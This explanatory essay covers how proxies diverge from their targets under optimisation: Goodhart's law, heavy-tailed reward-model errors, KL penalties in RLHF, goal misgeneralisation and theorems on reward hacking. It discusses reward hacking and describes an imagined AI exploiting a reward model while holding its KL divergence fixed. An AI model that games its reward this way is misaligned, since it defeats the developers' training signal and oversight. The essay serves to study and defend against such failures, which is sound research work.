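# How proxies stop tracking their targets as learning systems grow more capable and environments change

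## What it means for a proxy and its target to come apart

In many past societies, people with higher social status tended to have more children. In *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies*, von Rueden and Jaeggi (2016) found that this link was modest among men. As birth rates fell, the link vanished or turned negative, according to Skirbekk's *Fertility trends by social status*, but people kept seeking status.

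Status in this case is a *proxy*, a quantity or goal that correlates with something else in some situations and that a system pursues in its place. That something else is the *target*, which is what someone actually wants, whether or not anyone can measure it. Evolution wants nothing, but reproductive success counts as its target because natural selection acts on it. *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure* (Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues, 2024) describes the same two elements: a target and an agent that optimises an approximation of it. Proxy and target *come apart*, or diverge, when the correlation between them disappears or reverses.

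Two quantities correlate when high values of one tend to accompany high values of the other. The usual correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation. It describes a particular set of cases and can change when the set changes. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give the example of a designer who programs a few self-driving cars to ease traffic among human drivers. The designer wants short commutes and rewards average speed, which is sensible because faster traffic means shorter commutes when people drive as they normally do. But a controller could also score well on average speed by holding a few cars at a slip road for an hour so that hundreds of others could race past. The correlation the designer relied on doesn't cover this behavior, because no human drives that way.

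Laidlaw and colleagues formally define a proxy in relation to a *base policy*, their term for the ordinary behaviour under which the proxy looked good. This excludes cases such as maximising the exact negative of the target. Doing so would ruin the target, but nobody would call that a proxy failing, because the two were never positively correlated.

### A changed environment and a harder search

A proxy can stop tracking its target if either the environment changes or the system searches harder for high proxy scores, even when the other stays the same.

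A proxy can stop tracking its target when the environment changes. Suppose a learner meets 100 training situations, and pursuing the proxy calls for the same behaviour as pursuing the target in 98 of them. A learner that has picked up the proxy gets 98 right, instead of the 100 it would get by pursuing the target. The other two are *distinguishing situations*, where proxy and target call for different behaviour, but a trainer may well attribute both misses to noise. Later the mix of situations changes, and proxy and target agree in only 50 cases out of 100. The learner now gets 50 right. Its skill and goal have not changed, but the share of distinguishing situations has risen from 2 per cent to 50. This is *environment shift*, and the training score could not have predicted its size, because the size depends on a mix of situations that the training data did not contain.

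Even in a fixed environment, an agent that compares more actions is more likely to find one where the proxy is wrong. Suppose there are 1,000 possible actions, and an agent takes the one with the highest proxy value among those it compares. For 999 of them, the proxy value equals the target value, and these values run evenly from 0 to 10. The remaining action exploits a fault in the measurement, so its proxy value is 100 but its target value is −50. An agent that compares ten actions drawn at random has a 1 in 100 chance of taking that action, while an agent that compares all 1,000 is certain to take it.

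| Actions compared | Average proxy value of the choice | Average target value of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 8.5 |
| 100 | 18.9 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 100 | −50 |

The number of actions compared is a crude measure of *optimisation pressure*, which is how hard a system searches for high proxy values, or how strongly some process selects the system for them. More pressure raises the target at first, but past some point the target falls while the proxy keeps rising. Researchers call this *overoptimization*. Across all 1,000 actions, the proxy and target still correlate positively, at about 0.22, but someone who checked only that correlation would learn nothing about the action the strongest agent takes.

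These causes are less separate than the examples suggest. Proxy and target are identical in 99 of every 100 choices for the agent that compares ten actions, but in none for the agent that compares 1,000. The environment is the same for both, yet the stronger agent meets a different range of outcomes, because the outcomes a system meets depend partly on which ones it can reach. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes how a system that optimises too hard leaves the region of typical outputs, so that relying on a relationship that held inside that region becomes extrapolation. A more capable system can therefore cause its own environment shift, and tests of a weaker predecessor will have covered only the predecessor's range of outcomes.

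### Training by reward

Much of the experimental evidence comes from *reinforcement learning*. The system acts, a program assigns a number (the *reward*) to what it did, and the training procedure adjusts the system to make behaviour that received more reward more likely. The system's *policy* gives the probability that it will take each possible action in a given situation. For example, a language model's policy gives the probability of each answer it might write to a user's question.

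In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. Nobody has a formula for how helpful an answer is, so developers train a second network, the *reward model*, to score answers. A starting language model writes several answers to the same question, people mark which of two answers they prefer, and the reward model learns to predict those choices. It usually gives each answer a score, and the gap between two scores determines the predicted preference. A gap of zero means an even chance, and a gap of one means that about 73 per cent of judgements should favour the higher-scoring answer. The reward model then scores new answers in bulk, in place of people, while the language model trains against it. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

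People compared only answers from the starting model. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that if the reward model has learned well, its scores should correlate with real quality on answers of that sort. But training leads the language model to produce other sorts of answers, on which the scores may not track quality. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) state in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* that optimising a policy against a learned reward model in effect shifts the distribution, so a reward model that is accurate on its training data may still fail to produce good behaviour. In this case, searching harder itself changes the range of situations. Laidlaw and colleagues note that with enough optimisation, the language model ends up writing nonsense.

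Developers therefore try to limit how far the policy drifts, and they usually measure the drift by *KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler). For a starting policy p₀ and a trained policy p, it is

KL(p ‖ p₀) = Σ p(x) · ln( p(x) / p₀(x) ),

with the sum running over all possible answers x. In words: draw an answer from the trained policy, work out how many times likelier it has become, take the logarithm, and average over many draws. Suppose the starting model gives answer A half the time and answer B half the time, and the trained model gives A nine times in ten. The divergence is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37. An unchanged policy has a divergence of 0. A policy that always gives an answer which the starting model produced once in a million has a divergence of about 13.8.

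During training, developers subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward, so an answer that the starting model would hardly ever have written needs a very high reward to offset the penalty. This keeps the policy near the answers that people actually compared. However, the KL divergence doesn't measure quality, since a large change in the policy can improve its answers and a small one can make them worse.

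### A wrong measure or a wrong goal

In the examples so far, the proxy has been part of the training signal. Average speed is the wrong measure of good traffic, and a reward model is an imperfect measure of a good answer, but a system that maximises either one is doing what its training rewarded. Behaviour that scores well on such a measure but does badly on the target is usually called *reward hacking*, or specification gaming.

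A system can also learn a proxy for the intended goal when its reward is correct. In *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in a certain order and rewarded it for exactly that. During training, the agent could earn reward by following an expert agent that knew the order. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed it skilfully and collected negative reward, although it could observe that the reward was negative. It had learned to follow the other agent, which had worked as well in training as learning the order. Shah and colleagues use the term *goal misgeneralisation* for cases like this, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal.

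The score can help distinguish a wrong measure from a wrong goal. In reward hacking, the score is high even though the result is bad. In the spheres example, both were bad, so anyone still computing the score would have seen the problem at once. A better measure would help against reward hacking, but it would not have helped the sphere-visiting agent, because its reward was already correct. Its training never included a case in which following the other agent was a mistake.

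Wrong measures are only loosely associated with harder optimisation, and wrong goals with a changed environment, although the standard examples do follow that pattern. Kurth-Nelson and colleagues discuss human drives as proxies for evolutionary fitness that fail with abused drugs or too much food. Those drives are goals inside the organism, and they fail partly because the modern environment contains new things to want and partly because people have become very good at getting them.

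### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

The best-known statement about failing proxies comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to target the quantity of money to control inflation. Of the several ways to measure money, each country tended to pick the one that had so far shown the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), the British economist Charles Goodhart recalls that some decline was to be expected after the oil shock and the property boom and bust, but he was struck that the breakdown seemed worst for whichever measure a country had chosen as its target.

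Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that any steady pattern in the statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The paper appeared in a 1976 volume, and the Reserve Bank of Australia lists it as the first reference to what became Goodhart's law. Goodhart meant the line as a joke, based on what the later account calls "some limited empirical observation". The observation is still more informative than it seems, because the chosen measure of money did worse than the others. An oil shock is an environment shift and should have hurt all the measures alike. Luck in the original choice would explain why the chosen measure fell back to the level of the others, since part of its steady record was chance. It would not explain why that measure did worse than they did, which suggests that the pressure had an effect.

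Most people quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 version of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." Her "target" is the number people aim at, which is a proxy in the sense defined above.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms that the slogan runs together:

- *Regressional*: the proxy equals the target plus noise, so whoever selects high proxy values also selects lucky noise. A basketball club that drafts on height alone gets very tall players who are not the best players.
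- *Extremal*: selection pushes into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. A wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for, so its highest readings stop tracking storm damage.
- *Causal*: someone acts on the proxy by a route that bypasses the target. A teacher who alters test marks raises the marks and teaches nobody anything.
- *Adversarial*: other agents with goals of their own respond to the proxy. British officials in colonial India supposedly paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

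The regressional kind is the mildest, and Manheim and Garrabrant stress that it is unavoidable with an inexact measure. The chosen option is worse than its score suggests, but options with higher scores are still better on average. The faulty action among the 1,000 belongs to the extremal kind, which *Embedded Agency* describes as harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as the system scales up. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example of the causal kind. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to reward length, and a policy trained against it then writes longer answers that are no better. The paper's experiments left out the adversarial kind, on the grounds that the models of the time were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately.

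Goodhart returned to the adversarial kind decades later in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023), which models a statistician who fits a prediction formula to honest data, publishes it, and applies it to people who gain from a high prediction, such as credit applicants. Each person inflates their own figures until the drawbacks of inflating them further outweigh the gains. Other things being equal, they most inflate the figures that the formula weights most heavily. The formula's predictions are then too high for everyone. Using the formula has changed the data since training, but to the statistician this looks like an environment shift.

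Manheim and Garrabrant count a collapse in the relationship between proxy and target as a Goodhart effect only if optimisation causes it. The learner that went from 98 right to 50 therefore falls outside Goodhart's law, because its situations changed for reasons unrelated to optimisation. The law also covers cases in which no harm follows. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) show that if target and error both follow bell curves and the target varies more, increasingly strict selection on the proxy drives the correlation among the selected cases to zero while the target keeps rising. They call this the benign case. A vanishing correlation is therefore a reason to check the target itself, which may rise or fall depending on the shape of the error's distribution.

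## The mathematics of selecting on an imperfect proxy

A proxy can be written as U = V + X, where V is the target and X is the error. Selecting for high U picks some cases with high V and some with high X. The mix depends on how common large errors are relative to large target values, and we can infer little about that from the overall correlation between U and V.

### Two worked examples

Suppose V and X are independent, meaning that the value of one carries no information about the other, and both follow normal distributions (bell curves) centred on 0. V has variance 1 and X has variance 0.5625. The variances of independent quantities add, so U has variance 1.5625 and standard deviation 1.25, and its correlation with V is 1/1.25 = 0.8. The target accounts for 1/1.5625, or 64 per cent, of the proxy's variance. With normal distributions it also accounts, on average, for 64 per cent of any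 particular proxy value:

E[V | U = u] = 0.64u.

The left-hand side is the average of V among cases whose proxy value is u. A case with U = 5 has an expected target value of 3.2 and an expected error of 1.8. A second measurement of the same case, with a fresh error, would average 3.2, which is why statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. It is the regressional kind of Goodhart effect, and here it never turns harmful. The top scorer among 1,000 cases has an average target value of about 2.6, while the best target value among the 1,000 averages 3.2. For a million cases the figures are 3.9 and 4.9, so the top scorer's average target value rises even though the shortfall grows.

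Now keep V as it was and change the error. In one case out of 1,000, X is 20, as if a scanner had misread the form, and otherwise X is 0. The variance of X is 0.001 × 0.999 × 20², or about 0.40, so the correlation between U and V is 1/√1.40, or about 0.85. By the usual yardstick this is the better proxy. Here is what happens when someone takes a million cases and keeps only those with U above a bar:

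| Bar on U | Accurate cases kept | Faulty cases kept | Mean V with rare large errors | Mean V with normal error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 158,500 | 1,000 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 22,700 | 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1,350 | 1,000 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 32 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 2.8 |

Faulty cases clear any of these bars regardless of their target value, so their average V is 0. At a bar of 3, the 1,350 accurate cases average 3.28, and the mean over everything kept is 1,350 × 3.28 / 2,350, or about 1.9. At a bar of 4, only 32 accurate cases remain, averaging 4.23, and the 1,000 faulty cases lower the overall mean to about 0.1.

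So the proxy with the higher correlation does better under mild selection and far worse under hard selection. The thousand faulty cases barely affect a correlation computed over all million, but they make up 97 per cent of the cases above 4. The mean of V peaks when selection keeps about one case in 120.

This example is lenient because the error can never exceed 20, so a bar of 22 would again pick out cases with V above 2. If the error has no maximum, V in the selected cases may never recover, however high the bar is set.

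### Light and heavy tails

The *tail* of a distribution describes how quickly the chance of exceeding x shrinks as x grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses the standard definition, in which X is *heavy-tailed* if this chance shrinks more slowly than any exponential, meaning that e^(tx) · P(X > x) grows without limit for every positive t. Otherwise X is light-tailed.

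The normal distribution is light-tailed. A normal quantity with standard deviation 1 exceeds 3 about once in 740 cases, and of the cases that exceed 3, about one in 1.4 million exceeds 6. A power law in which the chance of exceeding x is 1/x³ is heavy-tailed. Of the cases above any level, one in eight is above twice that level. When a sum such as U = V + X is very large, and V and X are independent and heavy-tailed, the most likely reason is that one of them is enormous, rather than both being fairly large.

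Kwa and colleagues study what happens to the average target when only cases with a proxy value U above a threshold are kept and the threshold rises indefinitely. They assume that error and target are independent. If the error's tail is thinner than every exponential and the target has no upper limit, they prove that the average target among the selected cases also rises without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stricter sense) and its tail is sufficiently heavier than the target's, the average target returns to its value before selection, even though the selected cases have extremely high proxy values. They call this outcome *catastrophic Goodhart*.

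They are no worse either, according to a comment on *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an earlier post on the same model. When error is independent of the target value V, a case with higher V needs less error to reach the threshold, so it is at least as likely to be selected. Selection can therefore fail to raise the average V, but it cannot push that average below its starting point.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study what happens between those end points by tracking the correlation between proxy and target among the top-scoring cases. In their *weak* form of Goodhart's law, this correlation falls to about zero, so further selection is useless, while in the *strong* form it becomes negative and further selection does harm.

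Suppose the target is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the error follows an exponential distribution, the average target among selected cases rises as selection gets stronger, then stays exactly flat. An exponential error that exceeds a given level does so by the same average amount whatever the level is, so among cases that clear a high bar, the proxy value gives no information about the target. If the error follows a power law, the average target rises and then falls sharply, back to the unselected average. A power-law error exceeds a given level by an average amount proportional to that level. Cases with low targets need larger errors to clear the bar, so they tend to clear it by more and to have the very highest proxy values.

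El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a rule of thumb from the power-law case. If the correlation is ρ, keeping a smaller fraction of cases than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.9, the rule is to keep at least the top 49 per cent, and selecting the top 1 per cent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is very cautious for other distributions. In the scanner example, the minimum would be the top 63 per cent, although the target kept improving until less than 1 per cent of cases were left. When El-Mhamdi and Hoang gave the target a power law too, with a thinner tail than the error's, selection became harmful only at around the top one in four million.

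### Why a KL penalty can fail

Developers who train a language model against a reward model rely on a KL penalty rather than a selection threshold. Kwa and colleagues show that the protection this penalty provides also depends on the tail of the reward distribution. If the rewards of the starting policy's answers are heavy-tailed, then for any average reward, however high, and any KL divergence above zero, however small, some policy reaches that reward while staying within that divergence from the starting policy.

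The proof builds such a policy. Pick a very high reward t, and let the new policy produce answers scoring above t with probability c/t, where c is the gain in average reward that someone wants. Those answers contribute at least t × c/t = c to the average. The KL divergence is roughly

(c/t) · ln( (c/t) / P(U > t) ),

which is the probability of the rare answers times the logarithm of how many times likelier they have become. As t grows, the first factor shrinks in proportion to 1/t. The logarithm grows, but under a heavy tail it grows more slowly than t does, so the product goes to zero while the gain stays at c.

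Suppose the probability of a reward above t is 1/t³, and we want a policy that raises the average reward by 10. The policy can do this by raising the probability of answers that score above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a hundred, which takes a KL divergence of about 0.15. If it uses answers that score above 100,000 instead, the KL divergence is only about 0.002. If the rewards were normally distributed with variance 1, a gain of 10 would require a KL divergence of at least 50.

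The construction also applies to language models because they write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the reward depends only on the finished text. If the target is light-tailed, a policy this close to the starting one cannot have changed the target much, so nearly all of the gain in the proxy is error.

Light-tailed error that is independent of the target gives the opposite result, and the average target rises without limit as the developer relaxes the penalty. With a penalty of weight β, the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(U/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. Since e^(U/β) equals e^(V/β) · e^(X/β), independent error leaves the distribution of V the same as it would be under a perfect proxy with the same β. But the rescaling requires e^(X/β) to have a finite average, and heavy-tailed error makes that average infinite.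 *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) similarly proves guarantees for learning with a KL penalty under light-tailed noise and leaves heavy-tailed reward errors to future work.

The failure result shows that bad policies exist, not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with an ordinary fixed penalty, reward and divergence will more likely both keep growing, and the target may grow too. They worry more about holding the divergence near a set value. They imagine an AI that can vary three things: the quality of its normal answers, how often it exploits the reward model, and how much reward each exploit gains. If the divergence is fixed, the AI can gain more from each exploit only by reducing quality or exploiting less often. Once exploits supply most of the reward, reducing quality lowers the reward less.

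A bounded reward would rule out the construction, but it may be wrong for the task. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading program whose designer caps the reward for profit. The reward then fails to account for very large gains or losses, which matter a great deal in finance.

### Are the errors of real reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the mid-sized Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The small model's scores for random tokens and Starling's scores for the Llama texts looked roughly normal. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

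Because sampling rarely reaches the extremes, they also searched directly for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with a usual 0.33, but Llama had almost no chance of writing it. A policy that used it once in every hundred answers would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. The heavy-tailed construction requires a large gain in reward from a small KL divergence.

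These tests measured the tail of the reward, so the tail of the error has to be inferred. The inference is reasonable, because a heavy-tailed error could produce a light-tailed reward only if the other part of the reward cancelled it out. The search is weaker evidence, because it covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, agree that open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They deliberately made the tail heavy by raising the size of each score to a power as high as ten, which keeps the answers in the same rank order. When they trained with a KL penalty, quality, as judged by a stronger reward model, rose and then collapsed. A penalty based on Rényi divergence kept quality more stable. So two reward models can rank every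 answer the same way and still differ in how safely a policy can train against them.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a policy to attack a reward model with arbitrary token sequences. Under a KL penalty, the upper tail of the scores grew heavier during the attack. Kwa and colleagues' theorem concerns the tail under the *starting* policy, so this result isn't an instance of it. The result does show that a reward model can look well behaved on ordinary text and still have extreme errors that an intensive search can find.

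### When the error depends on the target

All the reassuring results assume independence, but Kwa and colleagues say that real reward models seem to violate this assumption. The result that the KL penalty fails under heavy tails does not require it.

Their counterexample uses only normal distributions. The target, V, is normal with variance 1. When V lies between −1 and 1, the error is normal with variance 4, and otherwise there is no error. The error averages zero at every value of V, so the proxy is unbiased, and its tail is light. Yet almost every case where the proxy exceeds a high threshold has V between −1 and 1, because a large error in that range is far more common than a large V. Kwa and colleagues give the limiting average of V as 0, but it works out to 1, the top of the range. Either way, selecting harder eventually stops improving the target.

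They suspect that this kind of dependence explains why experiments find overoptimization even though reward models look light-tailed. Answers with large errors may also tend to be bad. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a related mechanism, in which the reward mixes true acceptability with a spurious component. If the two are correlated in the preference data but not in deployment, training can lower the true acceptance rate even though the reward looked predictive.

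When the error depends on the target, selecting on the proxy can also make the target worse without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has an average of zero and the same variance at every target value, but its tail is heaviest where the target is worst. Selection then drives the average target towards minus infinity. They also simulate a recommender system whose user gradually comes to like whatever it shows, an effect that the designer's measure underestimates. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the measure and the true goal had a correlation of 0.8, the same as in the normal example above. The version that scored best on the measure scored 986 on the true goal, while the highest score among all versions was 56,539.

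Majka and El-Mhamdi work out two dependent cases exactly. In one, target and error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c (a measure of how far they move together). Among cases above a high bar m, the average target is close to

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) · m.

With a = 1, b = 0.5625 and c = 0, the slope is again 0.64. A covariance of 0.3 lowers it to 0.60, because error makes up more of each high score, and a covariance of −0.3 raises it to 0.73. As long as everything is jointly normal, the slope is negative only if a + c is negative. In that case the proxy and target are negatively correlated from the start and nobody would have chosen the proxy, so selection cannot turn a good proxy into a harmful one.

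In the other case, the target is never negative, the error follows a power law overall, and large errors occur mostly when the target is close to zero. Selection drives the target to its minimum, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter, which is the reverse of what happens when the error is independent of the target. With a very heavy tail, even a candidate with a decent target value can have a huge error, whereas with a lighter tail only those with the lowest target values can. Ranking proxies by danger therefore requires knowing where the large errors fall as well as how heavy the tail is.

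Majka and El-Mhamdi also redefine the forms of Goodhart's law by what happens to the target, so the same word can mean different things in the two papers:

| Target and error | Average target under ever harder selection | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both normal, target varies more | Rises without limit | Very weak | Benign |
| Bounded target, independent exponential error | Rises, then stays flat below its maximum | Weak | Weak |
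| Bounded target, independent power-law error | Rises, then falls back to the unselected average | Strong | Weak |
| Power-law error, largest when the target is low | Falls to its minimum | Not covered | Strong |

### Do the tails come apart?

Outside the technical literature, people usually know this mathematics by the slogan "the tails come apart". The slogan comes from the essay *Why the tails come apart* (2015), first posted on the forum LessWrong in 2014. For example, the tennis players with the fastest recorded serves are very good, but they are not the best players of their time. On a scatter plot, two correlated quantities form a tilted ellipse, whose rightmost point is not its highest.

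The essay explains this with a model in which wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, which are independent. Suppose 10 people are four standard deviations above average in intelligence and 500 are three above. The 10 will be roughly average in conscientiousness. Among the 500, someone is likely to be two standard deviations above average in conscientiousness, and that person is richer than the typical member of the 10.

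Scott Alexander's *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* spread the idea further, with the example that the person with the strongest arm doesn't have the strongest grip. The phrase "tails coming apart" sounds more alarming than the original essay's argument. In the normal case, the top scorer on the proxy is unlikely to be the best on the target, but the original essay makes clear that the top scorer is still the best bet. Its model also gives no reason for the target to fall as the proxy rises.

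A 2026 reply, *Why the tails (sometimes) don’t come apart*, starts from Arnold Schwarzenegger, who reached the top in bodybuilding, film and politics and made a fortune in property. If 100,000 elite positions across all fields went to people drawn independently from eight billion, the expected number of people holding four of them would be about one in a hundred billion. By the essay's count, there are four or five. It explains that success in one field helps people enter the next, as when bodybuilding fame led to film roles and film fame to the governorship. When extremes share a cause or contribute to one another, an extreme value of one quantity makes an extreme value of the other more likely. Statisticians call this *tail dependence*. Among cases in the top fraction of one quantity, the share that is also in the top fraction of the other stays above zero as that fraction shrinks. For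 two normally distributed quantities with a correlation below 1, that share goes to zero.

The head count is poor evidence for tail dependence. For two fields, the essay reports about 50 double elites, compared with about one expected under independence. But the essay presents independence only as a point of comparison, and ordinary correlation can account for much of the gap. If two fields each filled 50,000 positions with their top scorers, a correlation of 0.5 between normally distributed scores would produce about 400 double elites without any tail dependence.

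The distinction is sound, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang's theorems include a version of it. When target and error both follow power laws, the one with the heavier tail accounts for the extreme scores. If the target has the heavier tail, the correlation between proxy and target among the top cases rises towards 1, so extreme scores become more trustworthy than ordinary ones. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier, the correlation turns negative.

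The reply leaves open which regime AI training is in. It cites evidence that traits of language models move together, including an experiment in which training GPT-4o on insecure code made it malicious on unrelated topics, so coupling can work in either direction. It also notes that correlations between traits on normal evaluations cannot settle the question. The useful measurement is how likely the desired trait is among models with extremely high reward, and whether that probability holds up, decays or reverses as optimisation pressure increases.

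## Theorems about agents that optimise the wrong reward

Selecting from a fixed list doesn't change the items, but an agent that acts in the world uses up resources, so increasing one thing often reduces another. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this with a person who values several attributes of the world and a robot that changes the world on the person's behalf. More of any attribute is better, but resources limit how high they can all be at once, and each attribute has a minimum value. The person gives the robot a proxy that counts only some of the attributes.

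### Leaving out something of value

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot maximises the proxy and the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends up at its minimum. The proof is by contradiction. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly without reducing the proxy and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy counts. The proxy would then rise, so it could not have been at its maximum.

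Their example is a recommender system whose designers care equally about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity take more effort and money, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers choose to reward only revenue and engagement. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 2 each, diversity and well-being start at 6 each, and nothing can fall below 0:

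| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Spare resources used up | 3.7 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| Best point for the target | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system improves the target, because it puts idle resources to work and then corrects an imbalance. After that, each further gain in revenue reduces diversity by more than the last. When revenue has reached 7, a small increase in it reduces diversity by about seven times as much.

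The loss can be arbitrarily large if an omitted attribute can fall low enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this holds exactly when the model satisfies a condition called *compactness*, which loosely means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or undesirable. Diminishing returns are one way to satisfy this condition.

The philosopher Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that compactness is the wrong condition. Suppose the target is the sum of two features, happiness x and beauty y. Resources require 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and neither feature can fall below 0. The best state has both at about 3.3, for a total of 6.6. A robot that maximises happiness alone ends with happiness at 4.25 and beauty at 0, so the total falls from 6 to 4.25 if both features started at 3, but rises from 4 if both started at 2. Compactness holds in both cases, so it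 doesn't determine whether the robot does harm. The theorem guarantees a loss only if the floor is low enough. With a floor of −1 for beauty, the total would end at about 3.3, a loss from either starting point.

Compactness also excludes every measure of value that has a worst possible level. Neth objects that surely a proxy can fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

Neth's replacement condition, *Actual Balance*, holds if some feature omitted from the proxy is above its minimum today and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. Maximising the proxy must then make the world worse than it is today. A university department that counts publications would satisfy the condition if no number of papers could make up for all of them being insignificant.

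This condition separates the two starting points, but it comes close to assuming the result. In the model, omitted features already fall to their lowest values, and Actual Balance adds the assumption that this would be worse than the present. So the theorem is mostly useful for identifying which fact to check in each case. It also describes only where the process ends, not how soon the decline begins.

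Both versions also assume that lowering one attribute always frees resources for the others. This assumption would fail for a recommender whose revenue depends on a healthy community, because reducing well-being would eventually reduce revenue too.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the target improves if the robot can raise the proxy without changing the attributes the proxy omits. The person can also keep revising the proxy, which works if the robot changes the world slowly and doesn't waste resources. Combining the two remedies works best. At each step, the person includes in the proxy the attributes where a unit of resources currently does the most and the least for the target, and the robot keeps everything else fixed. The world then converges on the best state that the available resources allow.

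Neth replies that someone who could measure all of that would hardly need a proxy. A more modest strategy is to stop when things start getting worse, which requires knowing only the direction of change. Even the direction is hard to judge, because the effects of optimisation may arrive late and a decline may have other causes.

### Proxies that can never mislead

Perhaps a designer could choose the omissions carefully enough to be safe. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy *unhackable* if no change of policy that raises the proxy can lower the true reward. Write J for the average total reward that a policy earns. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

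J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the owner rewards only the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the owner. If the owner rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, the proxy is unhackable, because no set of rooms is worth less to the owner than a set with a lower proxy score.

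The proxy is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. Suppose the robot cleans the bedroom and kitchen with probability 0.9 and otherwise does nothing. On average, this policy earns 0.9 on the proxy and 1.8 in true reward. Always cleaning only the attic earns 1 on both, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, in every environment with finitely many states and actions, if all random policies are available, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or gives every policy the same score. To see why, consider an agent that can choose between two policies at random at the start and then follow the one it chose. Suppose the proxy and the true reward agree on the best policy and the worst one. Some third policy P has the same true reward as a 30 per cent chance of the best policy and a 70 per cent chance of the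 worst, but the same proxy reward as a 60 per cent chance of the best. A mixture with a 45 per cent chance of the best then gets more true reward than P but less proxy reward, so the proxy is hackable. To rule this out, the two percentages must match for every policy, which makes the rankings identical.

For any finite list of policies with some variety in it, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. Restricting the policies to those that score close to the maximum on the proxy isn't enough to make such a proxy possible, because even a small region of policies contains enough mixtures to rule it out.

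The theorem counts every pair of policies, including pairs that training would never compare, so it is less alarming than it looks. A dishwashing robot's reward is hackable because a policy that solved climate change but left the dishes dirty would score worse than one that washed them, even though people would prefer the first. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and say that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. They still conclude that learned rewards "cannot be safely optimized", which goes further than the proof. The proof shows that no proxy is safe under every conceivable change of policy, but how often training makes a harmful change remains an open question.

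### Policies as points in a polytope

Karwowski and colleagues study the policies that training passes through on its way to the maximum. A policy's *occupancy measure*, written η, is how often the policy performs each action in each state, with later steps given less weight. These frequencies make the policy a point in a space with one dimension for each pair of state and action. The possible policies together form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners are the policies without randomness.

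A reward function gives a number to each pair of state and action, so it is a direction in the same space. A policy's expected reward is the sum of frequency times reward, or

J(π) = η · R.

Training on the proxy moves the point in the proxy's direction. If the angle between proxy and true reward is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises too, at least until the point reaches a face of the polytope. The point cannot leave the polytope, so it then moves along the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy.

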